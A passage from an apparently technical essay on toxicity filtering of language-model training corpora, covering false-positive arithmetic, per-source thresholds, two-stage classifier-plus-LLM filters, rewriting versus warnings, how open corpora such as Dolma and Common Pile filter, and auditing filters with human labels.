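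Solving the formula for the false-positive rate $f$ shows how accurate a classifier would have to be. For a base rate $b$, a detection rate $r$ and a target precision $q$,

$$f = \frac{rb(1-q)}{q(1-b)}.$$

If 0.1% of texts are toxic, even 50% precision requires a false-positive rate of 0.09%, or about one harmless text in 1,100. Perspective wrongly flagged roughly one in 700 code review comments, so a rate that low may be possible, but those comments were written in sentences.

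The amount of text that a filter deletes at once matters too. An average book in Gopher's corpus makes about 70 samples of 2,000 tokens. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless samples, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one sample in a harmless book is

$$1 - 0.99^{70} \approx 0.51.$$

A rule that deletes any document with a flagged passage would remove half of the harmless books but only about 1% of the harmless short web pages. Deleting only the flagged passage avoids this but leaves a gap in the text.

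### Exempting a source or changing its threshold

The simplest remedy is to exempt a source from filtering. For the developer with the four-to-one preference, filtering a source with a base rate of 0.1% does more good than harm only if the filter's false-positive rate is below about 0.36%. Above that, exempting the source is better, even though all 100 toxic texts in every 100,000 stay in the corpus.

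Exempting a source from the filter works badly when the source is less clean than its name suggests. An exemption would keep the few abusive comments in a code collection, which may be tolerable, but it would also keep all the pornographic dialogue in a collection of self-published novels.

A separate threshold for each source is more flexible. With human labels for each source, a developer can fit a calibration curve like Wu and Resnick's and find the score at which a fifth of the texts are toxic. That might be 0.4 for forum posts and 0.9 for manuals. If the classifier gives high scores to enough harmless texts from a source, there may be no such score, and the developer has to exempt the source or find a better classifier.

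Labels are expensive, so some developers set thresholds from the scores alone. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web corpus, compares several ways to adapt English quality filters to other languages. One removes the same fraction of text as in English. Another sets the threshold the same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English. A third multiplies the English threshold by the ratio of the other language's median score to the English median.

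Not all of these rules work for toxicity scores. Suppose prose has a median score of 0.07 and a threshold of 0.5, while code has a median of 0.14. Scaling the threshold in proportion to the median would give code a threshold of 1.0, and the filter would delete almost no code.

The developers of the open language model Apertus remove the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language (*Apertus*, 2025). This relative threshold prevents a classifier that scores everything in one language too high from deleting most of that language. But it removes 5% whether or not 5% is toxic. If only 0.1% of a source's documents are toxic, then even with a perfect ranking, only 2% of the removed documents are toxic. If 20% are toxic, at least three-quarters of the toxic documents stay in.

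All such rules treat a source's higher scores as measurement error. That is probably about right for code, but for modern fiction it would hide a real difference in content.

A source can also be too broad a category for setting a threshold. Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Data Everywhere*, classified web pages from over 90 Common Crawl snapshots by topic, quality and toxicity. Pages on sensitive subjects, mostly news articles about events such as wars and protests, had the third-highest share of high-quality documents of any topic. The researchers found that such text may also have high toxicity scores, and they think this explains why toxicity filters have made models less accurate. A threshold that suits a forum may therefore be wrong for a news report from the same web crawl.

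### Training a classifier for the source

A classifier trained on the right kind of text could reduce the errors themselves. The main cost is labelling that text. Arnett and colleagues could not afford to have people check all their labels, so they relied on the language model Llama 3.1. Llama took 205 minutes to rate 100,000 passages on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, so rating all 2 million would take about 68 hours. The finished classifier, Celadon, takes only 5 minutes per 100,000, which makes it practical for a whole corpus.

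The drawback is that the classifier learns the labeller's mistakes, as Celadon probably did with violence. It is also out of domain on text unlike its training data. The Apertus developers trained their own classifier for each language on the labels that Arnett and colleagues published, adding a set of social media comments for Chinese. Those labels come from old books and newspapers, but Apertus was trained mostly on modern web pages, so the classifiers may mislabel text such as forum posts.

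### Sending some texts to a language model

A two-stage filter scores every text with a classifier that needs little compute, then uses a large language model to assess only some of them. CuratorKIT, an open-source library described by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), works this way. It prepares the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining, but the method would also work on a pretraining corpus.

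The CuratorKIT library runs Detoxify on each text and takes the highest of six scores, each for a different kind of toxicity. With the settings in the published example, it accepts texts that score below 0.1 and rejects those above 0.5. A language model can then judge the texts in between. For clinical, legal or social-science text, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend raising the lower limit to 0.2, because such text often discusses sensitive topics without being toxic. CuratorKIT also saves every rejected text with the reason, so a developer can check the decisions.

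The number of texts sent to the language model depends heavily on the lower limit of the score range. In NVIDIA's corpus, about 61% of samples had Perspective scores between 0.1 and 0.5, but only 22% scored between 0.2 and 0.5. A classifier that gave scores closer to 0 or 1 would send fewer texts to the language model.

This design helps with uncertain scores but doesn't correct wrong scores near 0 or 1. A harmless program that scores 0.2 goes to the language model, which can approve it, but the filter would reject the biblical food laws, which scored 0.99 with another classifier, without further review. The two-stage filter can't keep any harmless text that a simple threshold of 0.5 would remove, because both reject everything above 0.5 and the language model can only reject more. Its benefit is that it can catch toxic texts with middling scores without deleting everything above 0.1.

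The language model has to review the high-scoring texts to keep the filter from deleting harmless ones. In the third row of the earlier table, the classifier flags 90 toxic and 4,995 harmless texts. Suppose a language model confirms 90% of the toxic ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. The filter then deletes 81 toxic texts and about 250 harmless ones, 95% fewer harmless texts than before, and precision rises from 2% to 24%.

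Using a second model to check the first one's flags assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes. If both react to any mention of violence, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. Still, in the audit by Minder and colleagues, Claude rated most of SafeLM's "severe" documents as harmless, which suggests that a stronger model can overturn many flags.

Neither version reviews low scores. A politely racist newspaper article that scores 0.05 passes the first stage, and the language model never processes it.

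### Adding warnings, rewriting or setting text aside

Milder treatment makes each false positive less costly. Arnett and colleagues add up Celadon's ratings for its five kinds of harm, each from 0 to 3, and treat a passage according to the total:

| Ratings | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Total of 0 to 3, with no single rating of 3 | none |
| Total of 4 to 6, or a single 3 and otherwise 0 | Llama writes a content warning |
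| Total of 7 or more | Llama rewrites the passage |

The researchers chose lenient limits because both Llama's labels and Celadon could be oversensitive. Llama also doesn't receive Celadon's ratings, so its assessment is independent of them. If it finds nothing toxic in a passage it was given to rewrite, it returns the original text, so a false positive uses some computing time but leaves the text unchanged.

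The sum of the ratings depends as much on how many kinds of harm a passage contains as on how bad they are. Each rating is at most 3, so a total of 7 requires at least three kinds of harm. A passage that openly calls for violence against a racial group could get a 3 for race and a 3 for violence, and with a total of 6 it would only get a warning. A milder passage with ratings of 2, 2, 2 and 1 would total 7 and be rewritten.

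Rewriting, unlike deletion, can also give a text opinions that its author didn't hold. Llama is instructed to remove the toxicity but keep the style and tone, so it may turn a thoroughly toxic newspaper article from 1890 into an argument against prejudice in the style of the time. A model trained on many such rewrites might learn a false picture of the period. A warning avoids this because the original text stays next to it.

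The easiest mild treatment is to store flagged text separately. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes GigaVerbo-v2, a Portuguese corpus whose developers moved documents with a toxicity score above 3 (on their own scale) into a separate subset, which takes up about 8 of the corpus's 842 gigabytes. Every document comes with its score, so other developers can choose a different threshold or use the separated text for research. The corpus's own models don't benefit from harmless text in that subset, but it can still be recovered.

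### What open corpora do

The table shows how the developers of four open corpora handle this. It covers only filters for toxic or sexual content. "None described" means that the main account of the source's processing mentions no such filter.

| Corpus | Web pages | Books | Code | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (2024) | two classifiers | none described | none described | none described |
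| Dolma 3 (2025) | list of blocked sites | no separate book collection | none described | none described |
| Common Pile (2025) | two classifiers | two classifiers on some collections | only on text from HTML files | no |
| Common Corpus (2025) | none described | Celadon on public-domain text | none described | none described |

None of the four appears to run a toxicity classifier on ordinary program code or Wikipedia articles. Books are the source they disagree on.

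In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two small classifiers on Jigsaw's comments, one for hate and one for sexual and other content unsuitable for work. They ran these on web pages and Reddit posts, which are fairly similar to those comments. They also used information from Reddit itself to leave out posts that their writers had marked as adult and everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums. Such labels don't depend on a classifier's score, and publishers' genre labels could serve the same purpose for novels.

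The researchers compared two thresholds on web text. Removing sentences that scored above 0.4 cut 5.5% to 7.3% of the content, and removing those above 0.0004 cut 29.1% to 34.9%. The stricter filter generally gave better models, but the researchers chose the lenient one to keep enough text. Most sentences scored near 0 or near 1, so a second stage for middling scores would apply to few sentences, and most of the classifier's mistakes would also have scores near 0 or 1.

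Dolma 3 is filtered differently from its predecessor, Dolma. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a blocklist of spam and adult sites for web pages, followed by classifiers that sort the pages by topic and quality. The code comes from a collection already filtered for educational value.

Its filter for personal data is a useful example for toxicity filtering. The developers found that the filter had to account for the document type, because an author's name and employer are normal in a conference paper but private in a bank statement. One language model therefore looked for sensitive information on the first page of each PDF, another identified the type of document, and a set of rules combined the two results. A toxicity filter could similarly identify fiction, court records or code first, then apply rules for that type.

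*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) lists the filters for each source. Its developers used Dolma's two toxicity classifiers to filter some sources, including web pages, court decisions, programmers' chat and GitHub discussions. They exempted others, including Wikimedia sites, scientific papers, Stack Exchange and British parliamentary debates. The toxicity threshold is 0.1 wherever they used the filter, although they say that they set separate thresholds for each source.

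Some of these choices are hard to explain by the classifiers' reliability. Books published before 1929 and old books from the Library of Congress are filtered, while Project Gutenberg's books, mostly of a similar age, are not. The filtered books also have scanning errors, which probably make the classifiers less reliable. The Wikimedia data, which is exempt, seems to include talk pages as well as articles. Jigsaw took the classifiers' training comments from Wikipedia talk pages, so the exemption covers the text that the classifiers should handle best.

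The published document counts also show that all the processing together removed 2.7% of court decisions, which often describe crimes, so the toxicity filter can't have removed more than that. The other filtered sources went through too many steps for a similar estimate to be useful.

For Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues used Celadon on the historical collection it was designed for. They filtered code by licence, file type and signs of low quality. Each document comes with information about its origin, so developers can leave out collections they distrust.

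### Checking a filter with human labels

The developers of a corpus can measure a filter's errors with the samples from each band of scores that Wu and Resnick recommend, provided that they check texts the filter keeps as well as those it deletes. For each source, they would:

1. Score the source in the pieces that the filter will keep or delete, and sample every band, including the lowest.
2. Have at least two people label each piece without knowing its score, using a written rule for depictions of abuse.
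3. Scale the results up to the whole source and report precision, the number of toxic texts missed and the share of harmless text deleted.

*The German Commons* (2025) ran text classifiers, including one for toxicity, on up to 10,000 paragraphs from each source, 385,467 in total. This gives small sources about as much weight as large ones. An audit could sample the same way, but it would add human labels, so its samples would have to be much smaller.

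To estimate a precision of about $q$ to within a margin of $e$, with 95% confidence, the number of flagged texts to label is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, q(1-q)}{e^2}.$$

The required sample is largest when $q = 0.5$, where a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 385 texts and a margin of 10 points requires 97. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the source.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a source has a million code files and the threshold is 0.5. The developers label 2,400 files:

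| Score | Files | Labelled | Toxic in sample | Estimated toxic files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher | 5,000 | 400 | 80 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 195,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 975 |
| below 0.2 | 800,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 800 |

The filter's precision is 20%, plus or minus 4 percentage points. It deletes 1,000 toxic files and misses about 1,775, so it catches only 36% of the toxic files. It also deletes 4,000 harmless files, or 0.4% of the harmless ones. For the developer willing to lose four harmless files to remove one toxic file, the benefit exactly equals the loss.

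The number of misses is much less certain than the precision. One toxic file in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with anything from about 20 to 4,450 toxic files in the lowest band. Even if a sample of $n$ texts contains no toxic ones, the true share could be as high as about $3/n$, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes around 3,000 clean texts. At three minutes per text, each person would need 150 hours to read them. The developers could start with the 400 high-scoring files, which take 20 hours, and save the larger samples for sources where missed text would do the most harm.

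Labelling errors matter most in the lowest band. If people mistakenly label 1% of harmless files as toxic, they will produce about 10 false cases among the 1,000 low-scoring files. Scaled up to the whole band, these would look like 8,000 missed files, ten times the estimate in the table. A third person should therefore check every low-scoring text that anyone labels as toxic, which adds very little work because there will be few of them.
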